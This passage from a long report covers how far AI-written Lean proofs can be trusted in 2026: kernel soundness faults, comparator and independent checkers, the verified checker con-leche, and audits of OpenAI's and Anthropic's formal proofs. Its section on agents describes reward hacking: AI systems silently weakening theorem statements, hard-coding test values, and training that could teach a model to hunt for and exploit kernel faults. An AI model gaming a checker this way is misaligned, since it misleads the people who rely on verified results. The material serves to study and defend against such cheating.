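One such fault can be enough to let someone "prove" anything. In Lean, `False` is a statement that has no proof, and every other statement follows from it. Someone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False` can "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, or its negation, in one more step.

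### Why rare faults matter more

If a kernel wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a billion, a million mistaken proofs from mathematicians have about a 0.1% chance of getting at least one accepted. An AI system that makes a billion different attempts to prove a false statement would have a 63% chance. Every such accepted proof exploits a fault in the kernel, so training that rewards accepted proofs would teach the system to look for more faults.

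These figures treat the attempts as random, but a capable system could also read the kernel's source code, find a missing check and build a proof that exploits it. Honest users were unlikely to encounter the Lean faults of 2026, though, because triggering them generally required metaprogramming. This is code that runs while Lean processes a file and can pass definitions to the kernel even when Lean's ordinary front end would reject them.

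### From Rocq to the Collatz conjecture

Early in 2026, people using Claude found faults in Rocq's kernel. Rocq had a history of such faults, and Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* attributes them to the many interacting features in its kernel. Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel, and nobody reported a soundness fault in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel to make it faster, adding support for very large numbers and more complicated data types, and the new features introduced some faults.

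On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel wasn't fully checking one kind of definition. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the fault required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted.

The next fault was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and containing no marked gaps. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The official kernel accepted the "disproof", and so did a week-old copy of Nanoda, the main independent checker.

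On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and released it the same day (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

The fault was in the code for nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data defined by the ways of building it, such as a list or a tree. It is nested if its definition uses another inductive type, as when each branch of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates nested types into a simpler form, and the translation could drop part of a definition before the kernel had checked it. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

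Kumar apparently meant to make a point. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post by two specialists, Max and Thomas, Kumar had found the fault and used it in launching a company whose product relies on Candle, a formally verified proof checker. Claude and everyone who reviewed the disproof could tell it was cheating.

Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could write such an attack. De Moura rejects this because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled proof files without going through the front end. The kernel itself has to reject bad definitions, whatever produced them.

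Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists fixes for five soundness faults, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and one possible fault. Two of the five could let a false proof past comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an external checker.

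Selsam used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False` in Lean, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the fixes. Two of the faults were in the kernel, one in its record of earlier comparisons and the other in its test of whether something is a proposition. The third was in the memory management of Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, and exploiting it required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

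### What each of Lean's checks rules out

On the Xena blog, Buzzard describes two extreme reactions to this news. Some people still believe that anything with Lean code must be correct, and others conclude that a Lean proof is now very weak evidence of correctness. The strength of that evidence depends on which checks someone has run.

Lean's manual describes increasingly strict checks. The simplest is enough for an honest attempt at a valid proof, which may still contain mistakes. The stricter ones are for proofs that may be malicious, including any unreviewed proof by an AI.

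| Check | What it guards against | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | Ordinary mistakes in an honest proof | Extra axioms, and code that bypasses the kernel or corrupts the running program |
| List of the axioms a theorem uses | Gaps left unproved, and assumptions someone added | Code that bypasses the kernel |
| Replaying the compiled proofs through the kernel | Proofs that the kernel never checked | Misleading definitions and kernel faults |
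| comparator | Hostile code, and a theorem that differs from the one requested | Kernel faults that survive export, and a mistake in the request |
| comparator with external checkers | Faults in only one checker | Faults that several checkers share, proofs that exploit a different fault in each, and a mistake in the request |

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows that the editor's marks can appear beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The proof exploits a fault in the runtime's code for cutting up text, not in the kernel. The company found the fault while trying out a method of code review with GPT-5.6.

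comparator avoids this kind of trick by never loading the untrusted proof as a program. It builds the proof in a sandbox, which is an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine, and exports the result as plain data. It then compares the exported theorem with a statement the user trusts and has the kernel check the exported proof. The exported file contains nothing to execute, so code hidden in the original can't reach the checker.

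In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested some of these checks on seven small files that all build successfully. One is an honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Five others appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one states that 1 is prime. The list of axioms exposed two of the false results, and replaying the proofs exposed one that had skipped the kernel. The other three passed every kernel check, including Nanoda's, because they were valid proofs that used misleading definitions or types, which could be caught only by reading the statements and definitions.

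Running more checkers doesn't catch a misstated theorem. One form of the Goldbach conjecture is that every even number from 6 up is the sum of two odd primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version that didn't require the two primes to add up to the target. It used subtraction that stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0 and 3 + 3 counted as a match for 20. Six kernels accepted the proof of this version. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even targets, and the pair 3 and 3 gave the right sum only for 6.

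### How independent are independent checkers?

Running several checkers helps when they make different mistakes. The chance that checkers A and B both accept a false proof is the chance that A accepts it multiplied by the chance that B accepts it given that A did. If each misses one false proof in 1,000 and their faults are unrelated, together they miss one in a million. If B also accepts a tenth of the false proofs that A accepts, they miss one in 10,000. If B has exactly the same faults as A, they miss one in 1,000, the same as A alone.

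The faults found in 2026 give some idea of how far Lean's checkers share mistakes. In this table, lean4lean is a checker that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean.

| Component at fault | Official kernel | Nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested inductive types | Affected | Not affected | Affected |
| Test for whether something is a proposition | Affected | Affected | Believed not affected |
| Record of earlier comparisons | Affected | Rejected the false proofs | Not reported |
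| Memory management in Lean's runtime | Affected | Not affected | Not reported, but it uses the same runtime |

lean4lean shared the fault in nested types because Carneiro had carried over the official kernel's method for handling inductive types. Nanoda is written in Rust by a different programmer, Chris Bailey, but it made the same mistake about propositions.

Nanoda also caught all the mistakes that Selsam had found by the beginning of August, four of which were confirmed or possible soundness faults. With the four in the table, that makes eight faults, of which Nanoda shared one. If Nanoda accepted one in eight of the false proofs that the official kernel accepts, two checkers that each miss one false proof in 1,000 would together miss one in 8,000, rather than the one in a million given by multiplying their error rates. Eight faults are far too few for a reliable estimate, and people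 searched for them mainly in the official kernel, but they suggest that multiplying the rates is much too optimistic.

The Collatz disproof triggered a different fault in each checker. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's fault, but its old version had an unrelated one in a different part of the program. Even if two faults are unrelated, a prover that knows about both can try to write a proof that exploits them together, and multiplying the checkers' failure probabilities then does not measure its chance of success.

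About a week before the Lean report, Jeremy Chen had reported the fault in Nanoda, Bailey's checker, and it had been fixed. According to de Moura, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. De Moura still recommends independent checkers, since the attack needed two separate faults and an up-to-date copy of Nanoda would have stopped it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for testing them. It would be hard to construct a false proof that exploits a fault in every one, but hardly anyone runs all 36.

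### Checkers that come with a proof

Carneiro describes three ways to guard against faults in a proof assistant. Testing mostly finds common mistakes, but soundness faults tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of. Writing a second checker can expose mistakes that the two programs don't share. Formal verification, which means proving that the checker never accepts a false proof, can rule out a whole class of mistakes.

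lean4lean began as a second checker, fast enough to check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 20% to 50% more time than the official kernel. Carneiro is also proving that it follows a precise description of Lean's logic, and has already found one fault in the official kernel this way. Carneiro's paper describes inductive types as the largest gap in the theory, and the July fault was in that unfinished part. De Moura says that completing the proof would have exposed it.

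Joachim Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, didn't want to wait for that project. On 30 July Breitner asked Claude to modify Nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on sets. Like the certificates for compiler runs described earlier, these justifications would have made each accepted proof trustworthy without a proof about the checker itself. After a few weeks the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner gave it up. Part of the work became a tool called lean-inductive-models, which proves that Lean's rules for inductive types hold. It later rejected two false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built using the fault in the kernel's record of comparisons.

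Breitner's next checker, con-leche, is written in Lean and has a proof that every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The model represents each Lean type as a set and each value of that type as a member of the set. A statement in Lean is also a type, and its proofs are the values of that type. The model represents `False` as the empty set, which has no members. An accepted proof of `False` would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche can't accept one.

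This rules out programming mistakes like those of July without slowing down checking. con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 69% as many instructions as the official kernel. In November people used it to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Several things remain in the trusted base:

- **The official kernel**, which checked con-leche's proof. A fault there could have let through a bad proof about con-leche, although anyone can recheck that proof with other kernels.
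- **The theorem about con-leche**, which someone has to read to know that it covers the right program and the right property.
- **The set theory** that supplies the model.
- **Lean's compiler and runtime**, which turn the verified program into one that runs.

Breitner dealt with part of the last risk by having AI translate con-leche into Rust, then using a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof that exploited Lean's runtime would also have to get past con-ron, which doesn't use that runtime. Since October, users have been able to run Nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and the official kernel on a project with a single command, `lake check --paranoid`.

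The size of Lean projects may soon limit who can use these checks. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of running external checkers won't scale that far. Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and on rechecking only what has changed.

### Why Lean can't vouch for itself

con-leche's proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from it. Most mathematicians work within ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Lean's logic needs somewhat more, namely ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the sets below any one of them satisfy all the axioms of ZFC on their own. Lean needs them because it arranges its types in an endless series of levels called universes, and each inaccessible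 cardinal provides a set large enough to represent another level.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reassures readers used to sets that they can translate their work into a logic like Lean's, and back again if they allow inaccessible cardinals. Carneiro and others had already shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if this extended set theory is. Two systems can meet that condition and still prove different theorems, but Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, show that these two prove the same statements in second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of them.

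Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The result applies to any system whose proofs a program can check and which includes enough arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a statement G in such a system that amounts to "this system has no proof of G". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the system proves G. It can also check that proof, so it proves "this system has a proof of G", which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G.
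2. The system can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves "if this system is consistent, then G".
3. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could combine the two results and prove G. By step 1, a consistent system can't do that.

con-leche checks proofs in Lean's own logic, and its soundness proof is written in Lean. If Breitner could remove the assumption about set theory, Lean would have proved its own consistency. Such a proof would be alarming, because only an inconsistent system can produce one.

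A stronger system can still prove a weaker one consistent. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The proof uses a small part of Lean's logic, with two universes and the rule that every statement is either true or false. It is useful to someone who already trusts that part of Lean, but not to someone who doubts Lean more than ZF.

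Another option is to ask people to vouch for a much simpler checker. *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009) starts with a proof checker, Level 1, that accepts only the most primitive steps, so people can establish that it is sound by ordinary reading and discussion. Each new checker, up to Level 11, accepts more powerful steps that make proofs shorter. This chain lets people trust a complicated checker if they trust the simple one, but they still have to judge whether the underlying logic is consistent.

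### Have AI agents exploited these faults?

Breitner, writing in December 2026, had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a Lean fault without being told to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. This fits the known cases, since Kumar's disproof was part of a company launch and Selsam was testing Lean deliberately.

Agents do cheat in ways that are easier than exploiting a kernel fault, though. The CertiRocq developer found that models sometimes silently weaken a statement, and Anthropic's AI-built compiler contained hard-coded values that satisfied its tests. An agent that can get its proof accepted by changing the statement doesn't need a kernel fault. If comparator prevents this, agents will have more reason to exploit kernel faults.

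Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post, have a $256 bet. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it but take 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. Either a misleading statement or a kernel fault would count.

Max expects this to happen because companies are training models on Lean proofs, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, regularly produces models that cheat. Max also suggests some of the faults OpenAI reported may have turned up when a model cheated during training. According to Lean's release notes, adversarial testing found the three later faults, which suggests a deliberate search, at least in those cases.

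Thomas also expects models to cheat and people to find more kernel faults, but thinks experts would notice exploits quickly. An exploit tends to work against one check and look odd in others. The faulty definition in the Collatz disproof, for instance, causes an error when someone writes it as ordinary Lean code. Experts can also inspect an exported proof without running any of the attacker's code. Thomas is more worried about an exploit hidden in a very large proof, since a model can write 100 million lines of Lean and people can audit only a small fraction.

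## OpenAI's mathematics releases and the people who audited them

On 1 August 2026, four days after Lean's developers fixed the fault behind the Collatz disproof, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a complete Lean proof. On 6 October it published another 722 papers, fewer than half of which included any Lean code. People mainly had to check the statement if a result had a full Lean proof, but otherwise they had to read the proof as well.

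### Ten results in August

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), each result settles a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. An internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscript with the model's help, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. In a piece of the same name, Willison (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

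Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much of the Lean code people needed to read. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, and the 12 files that state the theorems take up 55.6 kilobytes, about 0.26% of the total. One of those files has 223 lines. If the others have lines of similar length, all 12 come to about 1,700 lines, which would take eight to nine hours to read at the earlier rate of 200 lines an hour.

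That estimate is too low, because the files contain 218 definitions of their own, and a reader has to compare each with the standard one. One file has its own definitions of Turing machines and the class NP. Kallel and El Louadi object that OpenAI didn't rely on Mathlib's definitions, though Mathlib may lack some of them. OpenAI's metadata describes the whole repository as "agent-reviewed", which Kallel and El Louadi take to mean that no human expert had compared the formal statements with the original problems.

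The 223-line file concerns a conjecture by Alain Connes. Mathematicians can build an algebraic object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, and Connes conjectured that, for a certain class of infinite groups, the algebra determines the group. OpenAI's theorem gives infinitely many different groups in that class with the same algebra. Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that OpenAI's groups weren't in the class because they failed the condition that every element except the identity must have infinitely many conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, other people found an apparent error in its group theory, and its text looked machine-generated. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi considered the dispute unresolved and concluded that the Lean proof had failed to settle it.

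The Lean proof should settle this point, though. Kallel and El Louadi themselves report that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If a sound kernel accepts the proof, the groups in the theorem meet the condition. The critique could then be right only about the manuscript, if the manuscript describes the groups differently.

The file's other definitions deserve more expert attention. One of them defines property (T), another condition in the conjecture, using only spaces in the same universe as the group (universes are the levels into which Lean sorts its types). Someone who knows both Lean and von Neumann algebras has to work out whether that restriction matters.

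### A review of the reviews

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, surveyed what reviewers had established about the ten results by 27 August. They examined 18 existing assessments, one to three for each chapter of OpenAI's manuscript, but didn't reconstruct the proofs. They reported that no confirmed error in a main result remained.

The assessments varied in depth. One reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated its central constant, about 0.6044, but did not rederive all the supporting estimates. The most serious doubts remained about Chapter 8, which concerns how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. The other found several steps too compressed to check and asked for major revisions, but identified nothing false. Sienicki and Sienicki class the chapter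 as incompletely verified.

Chapter 6 is about players who play many copies of a game at once. Auditors objected early on that one of its lemmas had a condition reversed. The condition in the manuscript used the probability of losing, written as a W with a bar over it, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which changed losing to winning. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which may have been false, but the auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

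Both chapters also had Lean proofs of their main results. A gap in the Chapter 8 manuscript would be a problem for readers, but it wouldn't cast doubt on a theorem that Lean had correctly checked. The reviewers spent much of their effort on arguments like these, which Lean's kernel had already checked in some form. The kernel could not check whether the formal statements matched the informal ones, and only some of the assessments addressed that.

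Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three claims that people tend to confuse. The formal claim is the proposition written in Lean, the published claim is the theorem in the manuscript, and the advertised claim is the achievement that people attribute to it. The kernel checks a proof only against the formal claim. Comparing the formal claim with the published one takes someone who can read both, and judging the advertised claim takes knowledge of earlier research. In Chapter 5, for example, reviewers thought the theorem was very likely correct but wanted a clearer distinction between the new result and the general methods behind it, which others had already developed.

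Later research sometimes gives better evidence than another review. Chapter 7 shows that in a lattice, a regular grid of points in n dimensions, it is hard to find a point close to a given location, even if the point found can be n^(1/400) times as far away as the nearest one. A later paper by Song shows that the task is still hard with the much looser factor n^(1/8 − ε), where ε is any small positive number. Any method that met OpenAI's tighter limit would also meet Song's, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if the definitions match. For the Connes conjecture, Zhou, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, independently found two different groups in the class it covers that have the same algebra. This pair is enough to refute the conjecture even if OpenAI's proof fails, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim about an infinite family.

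The audit carries limited weight. Mikołaj Sienicki works at the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology in Warsaw. Krzysztof Sienicki lists as an affiliation the chair of theoretical physics at Naturally Intelligent Systems, which also published one of the standards that reviewers were supposed to follow. Both were also involved in the reviews, since they cite their own revised audit as the one that withdrew the Chapter 6 objection. They acknowledge that 18 documents do not mean 18 independent reviewers, and they couldn't tell how much AI had contributed to some of the documents.

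### 722 papers in October

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the second release, which included Lean versions of "many of the proofs", and promised to add more. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that much computing at $100 to $1,000.

This average seems to leave out the problems that led to no results. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and only 372 led to results. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the full cost per result would be about 11 times this average.

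Reports on the release count different things. In the November post on the Xena blog discussed earlier, Buzzard counts papers in one place and theorems in another:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems OpenAI gave the model | TechSpot |
| 372 | Problems on which OpenAI reported a result | Leech and colleagues |
| 63% of the 372 (about 234) | Problems OpenAI says the model fully solved | Leech and colleagues |
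| 722 | Papers about those results | Leech and colleagues |
| About 45% of the 722 (about 325) | Papers with some Lean code | Xena |
| 290 | Theorems with Lean code | Xena |
| 42% | Share with a "complete Lean certificate", though whether of problems or papers is unclear | Leech and colleagues |

By these figures, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems OpenAI gave it. If the proofs are right, it still solved a very large number of open problems.

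OpenAI's notes warn that results without Lean proofs may contain errors, as Chen (2026) reported the next day in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. In November Buzzard also counted three retractions, all of papers without Lean code, and attributed them to a sign error. These are less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without code, but people can find errors only in papers they have read closely.

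An error in one paper can also undermine others. One of the most important papers shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote.

By then, no one had also confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. If a specialist needed two days to compare each of the 290 theorems with its formal version, the work would take 580 days, and no single person knows all the fields involved. Before the October release, Kallel and El Louadi had described how the number of statements a field can audit depends on how much time its experts have and how long each audit takes, while the number of new proofs depends mostly on a company's computing budget. AI judges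 could do some of the auditing, within the limits reported in the textbook study discussed earlier.

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard sets out four questions that someone should answer before relying on an AI-written Lean proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof depend on a fault in the checker?

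For many of the October papers, nobody had yet run all four tests, though Buzzard had no reason to expect the papers to fail any of them.

The first question rules out the apparent Lean proofs of about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, because the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in its own right and points out that OpenAI never claimed the code proved more. OpenAI had apparently published before some of the formal proofs were finished. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have taken Lech's conjecture as proved.

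The code for the corollary is in a folder of statements meant for comparator, the tool that checks whether a proof establishes a given statement. A successful check would confirm the corollary but would not show whether Lech's conjecture is true.

Other statements are quick to check. A 199-page paper in the same release proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement of this result takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. November's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis has since superseded the result.

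The second question needs only a suitable computer, though Buzzard compiles AI-written code in a sandbox in case it is malicious.

Code can compile without proving anything, so the third question is separate. According to a discussion under Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, were invalid because of a bug in an old version of Lean. When a certain search command failed, Lean could fill the gap with its placeholder for a missing proof without warning. Listing the axioms would have exposed the placeholder.

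*Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) suggests answering the first and third questions together by extracting the main theorem and the definitions it needs into a separate project with the proofs left blank. A person reads that project, and software then checks that the full version proves exactly the same statement. *Updates* (GasStationManager, 2026) offers a template for this, with a folder for theorem statements only. OpenAI's August release separated statements from proofs in the same way.

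Rute also suggests checking unfamiliar definitions by proving simple facts that only the right definition would satisfy. This resembles Hickey's practice of turning the results a reader would expect into theorems, and an AI can write the proofs. The method would suit the 218 definitions in the August release, although an expert would still have to choose the facts.

The fourth question was a concern for the August proofs. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the repository specified Lean 4.32.0, which is older than the versions that fixed July's kernel faults. But OpenAI had supplied settings for checking the proofs with comparator and a second kernel, so anyone worried about those faults could run a stricter check.

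### A counterexample checked in five minutes

Some AI-written proofs take very little time to audit. Buzzard's July 2026 Xena post, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, describes one that took less than five minutes to audit.

In a group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. Alexander Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for finite flat group schemes, which are geometric counterparts of groups. Torti traces the question to Grothendieck's seminar notes SGA 3 in *Lagrange's theorem for a class of finite flat group schemes*. Pierre Deligne proved in 1969 that the answer is yes when the order of combination doesn't matter. The general question stayed open for about 60 years.

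On 11 July another mathematician told Buzzard that OpenAI's model Sol had found a counterexample, and sent him a 12-page PDF. Buzzard refused to read AI-written mathematics in ordinary language and asked for a Lean version. This was sensible, because he had recently missed a false claim in another AI-written PDF, and a formalisation tool had caught it by finding a counterexample. Four hours later, Anthropic's model Fable had turned the PDF from Sol's result into 1,076 lines of Lean.

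Buzzard scanned the file to make sure it contained only theorems, then compiled it on a laptop. The proof compiled. The theorem was that a counterexample exists, and its statement used only concepts from Mathlib. The counterexample is a group scheme of order 4 in which combining an element with itself four times doesn't always give the identity.

The check was quick mainly because Mathlib already had the definitions it needed. Mathematicians can describe these group schemes with algebraic structures called Hopf algebras, and other people had already examined Mathlib's definition of a Hopf algebra. OpenAI's theorem about the Connes conjecture also asserts that counterexamples exist, but its statement needs 22 definitions of its own.

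The file was also short enough to scan for metaprogramming, which was generally needed to exploit the kernel faults found that summer, so reading it gave some protection against such faults. Buzzard, who helps maintain Mathlib and had once spent a week working on Grothendieck's question, was unusually well qualified to read it. Someone who knew only the mathematics or only Lean would have needed more time or a colleague's help.

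### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Even a careful audit leaves most mathematicians relying on someone else's check. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, objects to this in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls believing them on that basis "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman thinks mathematicians don't know that a result is true until they have studied it and convinced themselves.

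Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. If you try to picture a straight line that crosses a circle at three points, you fail and come to see why two is the maximum. Friedman accepts that Lean automates the sceptic's part in such an exchange, but the person who receives the certificate hasn't taken part in the exchange.

Lean's design partly addresses this because users can export proofs and check them independently, as de Moura emphasises in a talk, so doubters don't have to take anyone's word for a result. Few people will do this, but most mathematicians also accept their colleagues' long proofs without checking them, because a referee or specialist has read them. Buzzard turned to Lean after he stopped trusting many human mathematicians on technical details.

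This reply addresses whether a theorem is true, but does little for someone who wants to know why. The history of another OpenAI result is useful here. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the argument, which they had checked themselves, and explained which earlier ideas it used. Their version gave other people something they could study, but the argument rests on a theorem in number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. In June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used Sol to produce a Lean proof that also covered the number theory. The work took three weeks, and the proof is 1.2 million lines long, about half the size of Mathlib.

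## Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis: proofs too long to read

Two other Lean proofs that AI wrote in 2026 are more than ten times as long as the 1.2-million-line disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November has 17 million. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read the first and more than 40 for the second. People do still have to read the statement, which is one line for Fermat's Last Theorem but thousands of lines for some other results.

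### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. In 2024 Buzzard started a project to formalise a modern version of the argument in Lean. The project has funding until 2029, and for that phase Buzzard planned to assume some deep results from before the 1990s. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a complete formal proof in 11 days, and Anthropic published it the following month.

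People wrote only one line of Lean code for the run, the statement of the theorem, though the agents adapted 106 files from two earlier projects. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who set up the run, occasionally told the agents which part to do first.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had built. Each theorem has a "card" with its formal statement, a description in ordinary language and, eventually, a proof. The cards form a graph that links each theorem to the ones its proof uses. The platform compiles each proof against only the statements of the theorems it uses, so an agent can rely on a theorem that nobody has proved yet. This let dozens of agents work on different parts at once. They could also search the descriptions for results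 to reuse. DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind Prove2Me, concludes that the agents' working environment matters as much as the model. The failed attempts support this, though the evidence doesn't come from a controlled comparison.

A false statement on one card could waste the work of every agent building on it, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that passed one review on the last day. A second reviewer found a counterexample by calculating a case the first had only argued about. Such mistakes wasted time but couldn't make the final theorem false, since the kernel would have rejected any proof of a false lemma.

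The run used about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5.1. That is about 460 tokens per line of Lean, close to the 493 per line in Hickey's project.

When the last card closed on the evening of 17 August, the platform marked the theorem as proved. The platform had checked the cards only one at a time, so one agent told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later built them as a single Lean project. Then comparator confirmed that the proof establishes the intended statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda also accepted the proof.

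A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores with 512 gigabytes of memory, so Buzzard had to borrow a machine. This is partly because the agents proved each card in isolation and often proved the same small facts again. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Another 31% of the bytes are automatically generated settings that keep each proof's surroundings fixed. About 11,700 files also set their own limits on computation, some 2,000 times Lean's default. These figures come from Claude's own assessment of the proof two weeks after the run.

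The agents proved many famous theorems only in the special cases they needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general versions. This doesn't weaken the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The definitions of modular curves and Galois representations appear only inside the proof, and the final statement involves just whole numbers, addition and powers.

### Does a proof show that the statement is right?

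Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups is different because its statement uses the difficult definitions. The theorem takes a few lines, but the file that contains it imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. Reading the roughly 5,600 of those lines that define the theorem's terms would take about 28 hours.

Buzzard argues on the Xena blog that the proof itself is the best evidence for these definitions, and a smaller example helps to test this. The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group is on a certain list, just as every prime number below 10 is on the list 2, 3, 5, 7. If someone mistypes the 7 as a 9, the statement about primes becomes false, because 7 is missing from the list, and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. Similarly, if the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group by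 mistake, the real Monster would be missing from the list and the formal theorem would be false. The proof therefore rules out every mistake that leaves a real group off the list, which is probably better protection than having a tired expert read 26 intricate definitions.

Buzzard's argument works against statements that are too strong, but not ones that are too weak. For example, "every prime below 10 is on the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 9" is true, even though 9 isn't prime. In the same way, a proof wouldn't expose a definition that let extra groups onto the list, and a definition loose enough to fit every group would make the theorem trivial. A proof also wouldn't expose a definition of "simple" that left out some of the groups the theorem is supposed to cover.

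Reviewers can test for the second kind of mistake by asking for more theorems, as Rute suggests for unfamiliar definitions. For example, they could ask for proofs that every group on the list is simple and that each sporadic group has the known number of elements.

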